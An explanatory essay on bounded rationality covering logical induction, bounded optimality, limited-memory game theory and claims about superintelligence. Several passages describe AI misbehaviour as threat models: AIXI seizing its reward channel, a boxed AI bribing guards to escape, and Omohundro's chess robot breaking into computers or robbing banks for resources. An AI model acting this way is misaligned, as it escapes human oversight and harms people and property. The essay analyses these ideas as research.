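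Automated machine learning tools have this problem too, because they search for a good program by slow trials. Hüllermeier and colleagues describe tools that start with methods that did well on earlier data. They also describe one that reasons about when to stop looking for new candidates and re-examine the most promising ones. They suspect that existing tools don't do this in a provably optimal way.

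So the designer faces the regress too, but it does much less harm there. An agent in the middle of a decision is worse off for every second it hesitates, while a designer usually works before there is a deadline and can spread the work over many decisions. If a computer searches for 1,000 hours and the program it finds makes a million decisions, the search time averages 3.6 seconds per decision. Bounded optimality defines what the designer is looking for but doesn't guarantee that anyone will find it, and the designer still has to stop searching without proof that it is the best time to stop.

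The best procedure also changes with the environment. In the example, the slow procedure is best for a deadline of seven seconds. If the deadline moves to six, it never finishes and scores 0, while the medium one would score 0.5. The kind of agent Ortega and colleagues describe has a similar problem, because its prior may come from an environment that has since changed. If that prior gives the better of two options a probability of only 1%, an agent with an α of 5 will choose it 60% of the time instead of 99.3%. An agent that learns as it goes may have no stable best program. Russell and Subramanian suggest that a program that isn't large enough will have to adapt to a shorter horizon and rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete.

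### Habits or estimates

A bounded-optimal agent doesn't need to represent how much time its computation takes. The list "quick, medium" contains no running times, probabilities or clock. As with the postal sorter, an engineer has already accounted for computing time when designing the machine's behavior.

Whether the best program includes an estimate depends on how much the estimate would improve the score and how long it would take. Suppose letters have deadlines of 3 or 8 seconds, equally often, and each carries a notice of its deadline. A program that ignores the notice can score at most 0.35, for example by always running the slow procedure. If reading the notice takes one second, a program can read it, run the quick procedure for short deadlines and the slow one for long deadlines, and score 0.45. If reading takes two seconds, the program can't finish even the quick procedure before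 a short deadline, or anything slower than the medium one before a long deadline. Its score falls to 0.25, so the best program ignores the notice.

Even the program that reads the notice may contain only two fixed rules, one for each kind of letter. Running it on faster hardware would show whether it also estimates its own speed. On a machine five times as fast, the slow procedure takes 1.4 seconds and fits within both deadlines. A program that tracks its running times could switch to the slow procedure for the short deadline and score 0.70, while one with two fixed rules would keep using the quick procedure and still score 0.45.

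Fixed rules also take up memory. An agent that meets many kinds of task on changing hardware would need a huge table of them, and a general method of estimating cost takes up less room. But the agent can't check every estimate with another estimate. Russell and Wefald's programs do part of the metareasoning in advance, so they can evaluate a computation quickly while running. Such a program represents the cost of its next computation, but it estimates that cost by a method that it never evaluates.

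## What can an agent believe about answers it has not yet computed?

An agent deciding whether a computation is worth running needs probabilities for the possible results, even though the actual result is already determined. For example, the definition of pi fixes its 10^100th decimal digit, although calculating that digit would probably take too long for any real machine. Someone who hasn't calculated it can sensibly give each digit from 0 to 9 a probability of one tenth, but standard probability theory requires a probability of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine, before anyone has done any arithmetic.

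*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to be unsure what a computer will output, even for someone who knows its program. If the output depends on a coin toss that the person didn't see, they have empirical uncertainty, which only an observation can remove. If the program instead computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, and the person hasn't had time to work that out, their uncertainty is logical and they can remove it by thinking alone.

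### Why probability theory forbids doubt about pi

If one statement implies another, probability theory requires the second to be at least as probable as the first. Drawing the ace of hearts implies drawing a heart, so drawing a heart must be at least as likely. In formal logic, "A implies B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so every statement implies every true statement. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that fact. An agent that follows the probability rule must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

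The rule assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka identified this problem in formal theories of knowledge in 1962. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes solving it as balancing how idealised a theory's agents are with how much logic they can do.

One traditional defence of the probability rules uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. An agent that gives both rain and no rain a probability of 60% would pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, exactly one of which will pay a dollar, and so would be certain to lose 20 cents. By the same standard, an agent shouldn't give a 10% probability to a digit it hasn't computed being 7. It would sell for 10 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is 7, and if the digit is 7, it would lose 90 cents whatever happens. But as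 Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990, the buyer only needs to know a logical fact that the agent doesn't. Losing a bet to someone who has already done the calculation doesn't seem to show that the agent reasoned badly.

I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker requirement for limited reasoners. He later used the term "dynamic probabilities" for estimates made in limited time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains that such estimates can't be expected to follow the usual laws of probability, because an agent has to do some computing to make them do so.

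In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the rule about implication so that it applies only once an agent has established that the implication holds. The agent could then give the digit 7 a probability of 10%, but it could seemingly also give the digit 9 a probability of 99% without any grounds. Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the rule leaves open which probabilities an agent should have before it finds a proof.

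### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. The reasoner publishes new prices every day and must buy or sell any number of shares at those prices. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems and adds them to a list. By day *n*, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.

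A trader is a program that looks at the prices so far and chooses what to buy and sell. In one of the paper's examples, the reasoner prices shares in "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about prime numbers, at 98 cents. A trader buys four shares in "1 + 1 = 2" and sells three in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and one in Goldbach's conjecture, paying $2.47 overall. The four shares it bought are worth $4, and the three it sold are worthless. It owes $1 on the Goldbach share only if the conjecture is true, so its profit is 53 cents if the conjecture is true and $1.53 if it is false.

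A reasoner can set a single bad price and still meet the logical induction criterion, which requires that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market. A trader is efficiently computable if it chooses its trades for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*, and it exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, for example, a trader can exploit the market by buying one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5, and it gains another 50 cents every day from then on.

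The definition values a trader's shares under every assignment of "true" and "false" consistent with the theorems proved so far. A trader can therefore profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose arithmetic proves that at least one of two sentences is true, but can't prove either one. A trader that buys ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents has spent $5 on shares worth at least $10.

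Self-reference could still make it impossible to find suitable prices. For example, a sentence can be true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. If it is, the sentence is worth a dollar, so a trader should buy. Otherwise the sentence is worth nothing, so a trader should sell. To prevent this, the definition requires the amount a trader buys or sells to change smoothly with the price. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

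Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm uses this fact. It lists all the efficiently computable traders, gives each a limited budget, and each day combines a longer part of the list into one large trader, with less weight on later entries. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. If any individual trader could exploit these prices, the combined trader could too, but the algorithm chooses prices that prevent this.

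### The price of a distant digit

The same argument applies to a series of sentences about pi, each claiming that a certain digit is a 7. The digits are so far apart that the *n*th sentence is easy to write down but impossible to check by day *n*. Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing each new sentence at about 15 cents. If one digit in ten is a 7, a trader who sells one share of each sentence receives 15 cents and pays out 10 on average, gaining 5 cents a share. The trader has to limit its open bets, because otherwise its possible losses would grow while it waited for the answers. With that limit it would exploit the market, so a logical inductor can't keep the price at 15 cents. It can't keep the price at 5 cents either, because a trader could profit by buying.

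Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* approaches 10 cents. When the proof process reaches a particular digit, the price of the sentence about that digit moves to a dollar or zero.

The theorem assumes that no efficient strategy can pick out digits more likely than the rest to be 7s, even by using the market's own prices. Nobody has proved this about pi. If someone found an efficient way to predict pi's digits, a trader could use it, and the prices would have to reflect those predictions. The figure of one tenth therefore depends on the limits of the reasoner as well as on pi.

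### What follows from the criterion

A logical inductor can also come to believe claims long before it can check them. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Confirming it for input *n* would require running the program, which might take centuries. The inductor learns the pattern and, for every large enough *n*, gives the claim about input *n* a high probability by day *n*. *Logical Induction* compares the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

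It also learns how statements are related. Even if it can't predict which number the program will output, its probabilities for 0, 1 and 2 come to add up to about 1. In the limit, its beliefs are fully consistent: theorems have probability 1, contradictions have probability 0, and sentences that can't be proved or disproved have probabilities in between. It develops accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities and learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

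A reasoner's track record can look terrible at times even when its probabilities are reasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where the sentences in each block are all true or all false depending on a single distant digit of pi. A reasoner that can't predict the digits should give each sentence a probability of 50%. If the tenth block is true, the reasoner will have given 50% to a billion true sentences in a row. Anyone who counted those sentences separately would think it was badly biased, even though they all depend on one digit it couldn't predict.

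### Why nobody can use it

These guarantees concern the long run. Someone could set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, and it would still meet the criterion, because traders can make only a limited profit from one bad day. The guarantees therefore don't cover an important decision that an agent has to make on day 23.

There is also no general way to calculate how long prices take to converge. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any price below a dollar, a day after which the sentence would stay above that price if it had a proof. The price of a sentence with no proof settles below a dollar, so for some choice of price, the sentence would be trading too low after the calculated day, which would show that it has no proof. But no program can decide for every sentence of arithmetic whether it has a proof, so no program can calculate these days.

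The algorithm is far too slow for practical use because it has to find prices that hold up against an ever-growing collection of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also say that it has no method for directing its effort at the questions that matter to a decision. An agent that needs to know one digit of pi, for example, would want to concentrate on that digit.

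*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation the reasoner will need for a task. So an engineer can't use the theory to work out whether a certain machine can solve a certain problem in an hour.

The restriction to efficient traders is also open to question. A trader with more computing time could work out the digits and win money from the reasoner. Some limit is necessary, because a reasoner facing unlimited traders would again have to be logically omniscient. But Garrabrant and colleagues chose this limit partly because it is mathematically convenient, and they note that a stricter one would give a less capable reasoner that runs faster. Their criterion therefore defines good reasoning relative to a chosen class of traders.

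The paper lists 17 properties that people have wanted in a logically uncertain reasoner, and its algorithm has the first 12. For example, the algorithm does not become certain of a general law as it confirms more and more of the law's instances, approaching all of them. No computable method can do this and also approach fully consistent beliefs. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) presents further results on the limits of computable inductive logics.

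### From beliefs to choices

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) report in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that building a decision maker by maximising expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities fails unless the agent sometimes chooses at random. They relate this failure to the fact that choosing an option involves judging what the others would have brought, which the agent never finds out. They didn't want to make randomising a requirement of rationality, so they developed a theory that deals with choices directly.

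In one of their examples, an agent can choose between a guaranteed reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to the 10^100th binary digit of pi (0 or 1). As with Savage's bet, standard theory can only recommend calculating the digit. Taking the 0.6 seems sensible for an agent that can't do that, and the new theory is meant to explain why.

It considers an agent that faces a long series of such choices. In each round, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward, and then learns what it actually received. It also has a collection of hypotheses, which are efficiently computable rules that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent must meet two requirements:

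- Its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have followed its recommendations often enough to have a reason for rejecting it. In those tests, the hypothesis's total shortfall must grow without limit.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a certain reward, which alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, and a bet on a new distant binary digit. Always taking the certain reward earns 0.5 on average, and so does always betting. Betting only when the certain reward is 0.3 earns 0.6 on average.

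The two requirements lead the agent to this better policy. One hypothesis recommends the certain reward and promises exactly that amount. The reward always matches the promise, so the agent's estimate eventually can't be lower. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. Testing it earns 0.5 on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting it either. The agent must therefore eventually estimate at least 0.49 in the low rounds and 0.7 in the high ones, an average of 0.595. Since it may not overestimate, it has to earn that much. Hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on raise this average towards 0.6. An agent that can't predict the digits can earn 0.6 only by almost always choosing the better option.

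Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and can bid up to its balance for control of the next decision. The agent follows the winner's recommendation, and the winner pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that overestimates the rewards from its recommendations soon runs out of money.

Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so even a discredited one eventually gets another chance. In one suggested schedule, the allowances for all hypotheses total about 24 units over the first million rounds. The agent's total overestimate over those rounds can't exceed that amount, which averages 0.000024 per round.

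Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent must use more computing time than the hypotheses it judges, but that the extra factor can grow as slowly as one likes. This is much better than the factor of 2^*l* in AIXItl, though the result leaves out constant factors, which could be large.

The theory also handles a problem that no amount of computing would solve. A safe option gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky one gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know its own choice. If it knew it would choose the safe option, the risky one would be worth 1, so it would choose the risky one instead. If it knew it would choose the risky one, that option would be worth 0, so it would choose the safe one. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such agent can exist. The bounded agent learns to take the safe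 option, because a hypothesis that recommends it and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always accurate.

Like logical induction, this theory guarantees good behaviour only in the long run. An agent that meets both requirements must eventually treat distant binary digits as even bets, but need not do so at first. The agent also seeks the best reward in the current round and ignores the consequences for later ones. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that nobody could have a theory that shows how best to use ten hours of computing on any given problem, or what odds to offer on Goldbach's conjecture. They contrast their approach with Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, which leaves the hard problem to the designer. Their own agents are easier to construct in general, but have no guarantee of doing well on a decision that can't be repeated.

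Philosophers have also looked for a standard that applies to everyday thinking. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) represent an agent's state of mind by several sets of probabilities, one for each situation in which the agent makes a choice. Each set has to respect only obvious logical facts, and more of these become available to the agent as its attention shifts. This resembles working through a proof, where each step is easy but the conclusion wasn't obvious at the start.

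### Changing one's mind without new evidence

An unbounded agent such as AIXI never needs to assign a probability to a digit of pi. It can be uncertain about its environment, but without new observations it has no reason to change its beliefs. A bounded agent might, by thinking alone, find a proof, an error in its plan or a better explanation of something it already knew.

Astronomers knew long before general relativity that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory couldn't explain. When Einstein's theory turned out to account for the shift, physicists counted the old observation as strong evidence for the theory. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would have been considering every possible theory all along, so the observation would already have had its full effect on its beliefs. Physicists had instead learned of a logical connection between the theory and a fact they already knew.

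A machine can be similarly uncertain about its own answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) discusses an AI system that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about what probability it would give to some other question. Statements about its own probabilities are either true or false, and enough computation would settle which. In practice, according to the paper, the system would probably give them intermediate probabilities, reflecting "computational uncertainty".

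An agent can be uncertain about the result of a calculation without having any idea how long the calculation would take. For example, a logical inductor can assign a 10% probability to an uncomputed digit being 7 without representing the time or energy needed to compute it. But an agent that weighs whether a calculation is worth the time and energy does need logical uncertainty, because it would gain nothing by calculating an answer it was already certain of.

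## Which conclusions about ideal agents survive when computation has a price?

People who write about superintelligent AI often ask what an unbounded agent would do and assume that a real machine would do something similar. Yudkowsky defends a version of this practice that he calls unbounded analysis, which means working out how a program would behave even though running it would take an impossible amount of computing power.

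### The chess machine that Poe ruled out

His main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. Poe correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside it, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. Gears can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but Poe thought no arrangement of gears could handle a game in which the next position depends on what the opponent decides.

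Claude Shannon's 1950 paper, the first on computer chess, described a program that could play perfectly, like Russell and Subramanian's player, by searching every line of play. It wouldn't have to predict the opponent's reply, because it would examine every legal one. The search is finite because a game ends in a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Shannon then described practical programs, which search only part of the way ahead and judge the positions they reach by, for example, counting the pieces. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, after researchers had found several new ideas, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move.

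Yudkowsky accepts that a solution that assumes unlimited computing power may come decades before a practical one. But he thinks that anyone who can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power is confused about what the problem involves. Edgar Allan Poe, for example, saw that chess is difficult because the possibilities multiply so quickly, but a faster machine would not have helped him because he had no procedure for it to carry out.

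Formal notation can hide this kind of confusion. A theorist might use a Greek letter for "the ideal goodness of a move", build a theory around it, and discover only when writing the program that nothing specifies how to calculate it. Theorists can find such gaps without having to make a program fast by trying to write one that would work on an impossibly large computer.

A precise ideal also makes disputes easier to settle. Because AIXI has an exact formula, nobody could claim to have meant something else when critics pointed out that it would try to seize control of its own reward channel. Yudkowsky adds that more capable agents may sometimes be closer to the ideal. Early chess programs, for example, had strange habits that came from their particular algorithms, while modern ones seem to a human observer to simply play good moves.

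### Problems that more computing would not solve

*Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this idea to AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what its designers intend. Someone driving across America in a petrol car plans around the roads first, because petrol stations are everywhere. In an electric car, the charging points might determine the route. Computing power and data are becoming so plentiful that johnswentworth treats them like petrol stations and plans around the problems that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. For instance, the owners of a perfect predictor would still have to turn what they really want into a prediction problem.

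A commenter objected that some problems appear only when computing is unlimited. For example, some theorists worry that a few of the programs in Solomonoff's theory of prediction would contain agents trying to manipulate the predictions. The reply was that removing a limit on computing can't make a problem harder, because every solution that worked within the limit is still available. If one algorithm that needs unlimited computing fails, the designer can use another. A problem is a good candidate for being hard only if nobody knows how to solve it even with unlimited computing.

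This reply is correct for one designer facing a fixed problem, but it can fail when removing the limit also gives someone else more computing power, as in some games.

Russell and Subramanian doubt that an ideal design leads to a practical one. They think early researchers were probably right to seek programs that could solve a problem in principle before worrying about speed. But they also believe, though they call this "unproven", that such simple designs may be poor starting points for making the best use of a limited machine.

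Chess supports Yudkowsky's view, since Deep Blue still searched a cut-down version of Shannon's tree. But nobody arrived at today's language models by cutting down AIXI, which so far supports Russell and Subramanian. The two views are largely compatible, because an ideal program can show what a problem consists of and still be a bad template for a working program.

Yudkowsky also concedes that the method has pitfalls. Nobody can run the code, so mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed. A theorist can also assume away the confusing part of a problem. For example, an AI with unlimited computing could decide whether to trust a successor it has designed by simulating it exactly. An agent has to be larger than anything it simulates exactly, so this solution works only for successors weaker than their designer and avoids the question of how to trust one that is at least as capable. Yudkowsky treats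 a paper that was too easy to write as a warning sign. He recommends stating exactly what the paper left out and requiring the next solution to include it.

Another pitfall is naming the confusing part of a problem without defining it. For example, AIXI does not model its own hardware. A theorist could try to fix this by adding a term for "the expected utility of all effects on the agent's own processing", but unless someone specifies how to calculate that term, the formula is no longer a solution, even for an unlimited computer.

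### Counting to the last round

Some conclusions about ideal agents reverse when the agents have limits. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) uses a version in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player loses 5. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 2 more by defecting than by cooperating, so both defect and lose 3.

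Playing many rounds lets a player punish a defection in the next round, but this doesn't sustain cooperation between ideal agents if both know that there will be exactly 100 rounds. Nobody can punish a defection in round 100, so both defect in it. Round 99 then can't affect round 100, so both defect in round 99 too, and the argument continues back to round 1. Constant defection is therefore the only outcome of any equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither player could do better by changing only their own. In experiments, however, people often cooperate throughout.

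*Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Neyman, 1985) showed that cooperation can return if the players have limited memory. The players are finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of states. The current state determines the move, and the other player's move determines the next state. An automaton needs only two states to play tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move.

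Suppose both players use tit for tat for 100 rounds. The only profitable change is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which brings 5 instead of 3 in that round. Defecting from round 99 onwards gains 2 in round 99 but loses 6 in round 100, because the other player then defects too.

An automaton with fewer than 100 states can't make the profitable change, which is to cooperate 99 times and then defect. As long as its partner cooperates, its next state depends only on its current one, so if it ever returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same loop for the rest of the game. It therefore needs a different state for each of the 100 rounds, which amounts to counting them. Counting matters because the argument for defection starts from the last round. Aaronson (2011) explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the argument fails if neither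 player can count that far and both know it.

Neyman's theorem also covers players that have enough states to count the rounds. According to the rough statement in Halpern's *Computer Science and Game Theory* (2008), if the game has *n* rounds and each player has between *n*^(1/*k*) and *n*^*k* states, there is an equilibrium in which each averages more than 3 − 1/*k* per round. With *k* = 3, the players can have up to *n*^3 states and still average more than about 2.67.

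In these equilibria, each player must use so much memory to remember and follow a complicated pattern of moves that too few states are left for counting. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* criticises this as fragile, because a pattern that uses up the machine's memory breaks down as soon as noise disturbs it.

The limits in these theorems are tiny for a computer. Halpern reports a result by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis that constant defection is the only equilibrium in a game of *n* rounds once both players have at least 2^(*n*−1) states. For 100 rounds that is about 6 × 10^29 states. A memory of *b* bits can be in 2^*b* different states, so a player needs only 99 bits, or 13 bytes, which is enough to record every move the other player made in the first 99 rounds. Neyman's theorem therefore gives no reason to expect two ordinary computers to cooperate in a game of 100 rounds,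 let alone two advanced AIs.

### A small price for memory

Halpern and Pass let players use as much memory as they like but make them pay for it. A program that uses any memory loses a fixed amount α. Tit for tat counts as using none, because the game itself tells each player the other's last move. Later rounds matter less, so a payoff in round *m* is multiplied by δ^*m*, where δ is between 0.5 and 1. Defecting only in the last of *N* rounds then gains 2δ^*N*, and tit for tat is an equilibrium for both players if

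α ≥ 2δ^*N*

and there are more than two rounds. With δ = 0.95 and 100 rounds, the price of memory needs to be only 0.012, while cooperating throughout is worth about 57. With 10 rounds it would have to be 1.2. However low the price is, tit for tat is an equilibrium if the game is long enough.

Here a tiny penalty for using memory changes the outcome from constant defection to constant cooperation. The argument that removing a limit can't make a problem harder also fails here. Without the penalty, both players can still use tit for tat, but it is no longer an equilibrium because each gains by counting the rounds.

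The result holds even if using memory lowers only one player's payoff. Halpern and Pass show that, in one equilibrium, that player uses tit for tat while the other cooperates until the last round and then defects. A machine that counts perfectly might therefore cooperate with a person for the first 99 rounds of a 100-round game because it expects the person not to keep count.

Whether the price of memory would keep two advanced AIs cooperating depends on how it compares with the stakes. If one unit of payoff is a million dollars, then in the 100-round example memory would have to cost about $12,000 to prevent defection. Counting to 100 takes seven bits, which would cost far less than that, so an AI would count the rounds and defect. Its designers would need some other reason to expect cooperation, such as uncertainty about when the game will end.

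### Rock, paper, scissors without an equilibrium

In the standard equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose at random, with each move equally likely. Halpern and Pass subtract 1 from a player's payoff for using a fixed strategy and 2 for using any strategy that involves chance, and the game then has no equilibrium.

Suppose Alice randomises in equilibrium. Whatever Bob's probabilities are, at least one fixed move does as well for her as her mixture, because an average can't be higher than the largest value in it. Always playing that move would save her the extra charge of 1, so randomising wasn't her best strategy. The same applies to Bob, so in equilibrium both would have to play fixed moves. But then any player who isn't winning could do better by switching to the move that beats the other's, so the game has no equilibrium. The argument works for any extra charge on randomising,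 however small.

Halpern and Pass also consider a version in which the first 10,000 steps are free and the only source of randomness is a fair coin. A player can toss the coin twice and play rock after two heads, paper after heads then tails, and scissors after tails then heads, starting again after two tails. This gives each move an equal chance, but no fixed number of tosses is guaranteed to be enough. A program that always stops within *T* tosses can produce only probabilities that are whole multiples of 1/2^*T*, which never include one third, so there is no exact equilibrium here either.

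This reversal matters less than the one in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If randomising lowers a player's payoff by only 0.001, two players who randomise evenly are almost in equilibrium, since neither could gain more than 0.001 by changing. In the version with the coin, a player who gives up after 10,000 tosses and plays rock departs from even randomisation by far less than one part in a googol. The ideal conclusion is slightly wrong, and the error shrinks as the penalty for computation gets smaller.

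### Predicting an opponent

Game theorists have studied a simple version of the common claim that a superintelligence could predict what anyone else will do. In their game, one player wins a round by matching the other's choice of heads or tails, and the other wins by avoiding a match. An automaton with *n* states can step through a list of *n* randomly chosen moves and then repeat it. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, presents a theorem by Elchanan Ben-Porath that a larger automaton gains almost nothing in the long run unless it has exponentially more states. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (2020) proves that about 2^*n* states, times some power of *n*, are enough for a single automaton to beat every *n*-state opponent in all but finitely many rounds.

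Again, counting states makes the gap look larger than it is. The list takes *n* bits to write down, and an opponent with a few times that much memory could record it and notice the repetition. A moderately larger computer would be enough against such a simple player.

A weak player can do much better with a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random to anyone with limited computing power. Halpern and Pass apply this to tennis. A server who uses such a generator to choose left or right is safe as long as the receiver lacks the computing power to find the pattern. A receiver with unlimited computing power would try every seed and soon know each serve in advance. A 512-bit seed has about 10^154 possible values. By Lloyd's estimate, that is far more than a computer made of all the matter in the universe could have tried since the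 Big Bang.

This protection works only if no shortcut exists, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. Some generators rely on large numbers being hard to factor, and Aaronson notes that a quantum computer could factor them quickly. An opponent could also steal the seed.

Exact prediction is just as difficult when the opponent is another advanced AI. Two equally large machines can't each contain a full simulation of the other and still have room for anything else. Aaronson explains that the Time Hierarchy Theorem implies a machine can't always predict another's output in substantially less time than the other takes to produce it. If it could, someone could build a machine that predicted its own output and then output something else.

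An AI may still predict a great deal about an equally capable AI without simulating it. A spectator can be sure that a strong chess program will beat a beginner without knowing any of its moves. An AI could prove something about a rival's program or learn from its past behaviour. An argument that two superintelligences would cooperate because each had good grounds for trusting the other therefore does not require the unlimited computation that simulating each other would.

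Even two AIs that knew everything about a game might not find an equilibrium. Computers can find an equilibrium in polynomial time when one player's gain is always the other's loss. No known method does this for two-player games in general, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Other conclusions about ideal agents are more robust. Robert Aumann proved that perfect Bayesian reasoners who start with the same probabilities can't knowingly continue to disagree, and Aaronson showed that this still holds when they can exchange only a limited amount of information.

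### A test for claims about superintelligence

These cases suggest a way to check whether a claim about superintelligence depends on free computation.

1. Identify the calculation that the AI would have to complete for the claim to be true.
2. Suppose that the AI stops early and acts on a good approximation. If the conclusion barely changes, the claim needs only competence.
3. If the conclusion does change, work out how fast the calculation grows with the size of the problem, and compare its price with what the answer is worth.
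4. Check who else gets free computation. A conclusion may depend on rivals having it too, or on the world standing still while the AI thinks.

| Claim about an advanced AI | What it would have to compute | Does the claim need free computation? |
|---|---|---|
| It would beat any person at chess | A partial search | No |
| It would play chess perfectly | Every line of play | Yes |
| If it pursued reward, it might try to control the source | That control would bring more reward | No |
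| It would never overlook a consequence of what it knows | Every possible proof | Yes |
| It would notice the last round of a game | A count of the rounds | No |
| It would know exactly what an equally large AI will do | A simulation as large as itself | Yes, in general |
| It would find an equilibrium in any game | A solution to a problem with no known fast method | Yes, as far as anyone knows |

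"No" in the table means only that the claim doesn't depend on free computation. The claim could still be false for another reason, for instance because the AI doesn't pursue reward.

Many claims come in a strong and a weak form, and the test can separate them. Suppose someone argues that no guards could keep a superintelligent AI locked up, because it would predict everything they did. This strong form is false if the guards choose their patrol times with a good random generator and keep the seed secret. The weak form, that the AI could predict enough to escape, may still be true, because it may not need to know the patrol times. With a good understanding of people, it could guess which guard was most likely to accept a bribe, and if it were right one time in three, it might need only a few attempts.

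## Would an AI save time and resources without being told to?

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, uses the example of a chess robot to argue that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to use its resources efficiently and to get more of them. Even if a robot's only goal is to win chess games, wasting electricity or processor time can get in its way. If its search program repeats half of its work, for example, it examines fewer positions before each move and wins fewer games.

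Omohundro (2007) explains in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* that anything a machine does uses space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do useful work. Whatever the machine uses for one purpose is unavailable for another. Economists call the value of the best alternative use the opportunity cost. If the robot spends a spare hour of computing on openings, the opportunity cost is the improvement it could have made in its endgames. The hour has an opportunity cost even if no designer assigns it one, because it is limited and could serve the robot's goal in more than one way.

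Omohundro derives the resource balance principle from this: an agent has divided a resource well when one more unit would do the same amount of good in any use. Suppose the robot divides 100 units of hardware between search (*x*) and memory (*y*), and its results are worth 2√*x* + √*y*. The best division is 80 units for search and 20 for memory. One more unit of either would then add about 0.11 to the value of the results. With 400 units, the best division is 320 and 80, and one more unit would add half as much, because extra hardware helps less when the robot already has more.

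The same rule applies to memory. An agent should keep a lesson that might save its life, such as one about tigers, in full detail, compress less important experiences, and discard those that will never be relevant again. Bostrom adds that an agent might even delete part of its goal if that part takes up a lot of storage and applies only to situations that will almost certainly never arise.

Making a program more efficient also takes computing, so it is worthwhile only if the program will run long enough afterwards. Suppose that rewriting a robot's search program takes ten hours of computing and saves 1% of all later computing. The robot recovers those ten hours after 1,000 hours of later computing, so it should do the rewrite immediately if it will run for another year, but not if it will run for only another week.

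The value of an extra unit of a resource also determines how much the robot should give up to get it, so the argument for saving resources is also an argument for acquiring them. Omohundro's chess robot would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. It might break into computers or rob banks, because its goal gives it no reason not to.

### Where the argument fails

This applies to an agent only if more resources would help it reach its goal, it has fewer than it could use, and it plans well enough to act on both facts.

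Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turn the argument into a small mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions, and an agent allots resources to each one. The resources determine which actions the agent can take there, and some actions produce new resources. The agent follows whichever feasible plan leads to the best final state. Extra resources can't make its best plan worse, because it can always leave them unused. They also consider a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that recovers the resources it uses, as solar panels eventually generate the energy that went into making them. If the agent is indifferent to what happens in a region, adding a cheap lunch there never leads to a worse final state for the agent.

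In the model, an extra resource never leaves the agent worse off, but it has positive value only if the agent's best plan includes an action that needs it. The model also assumes a single agent with unbounded computation. By contrast, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players with limited memory can end up worse off if both gain enough to count the rounds.

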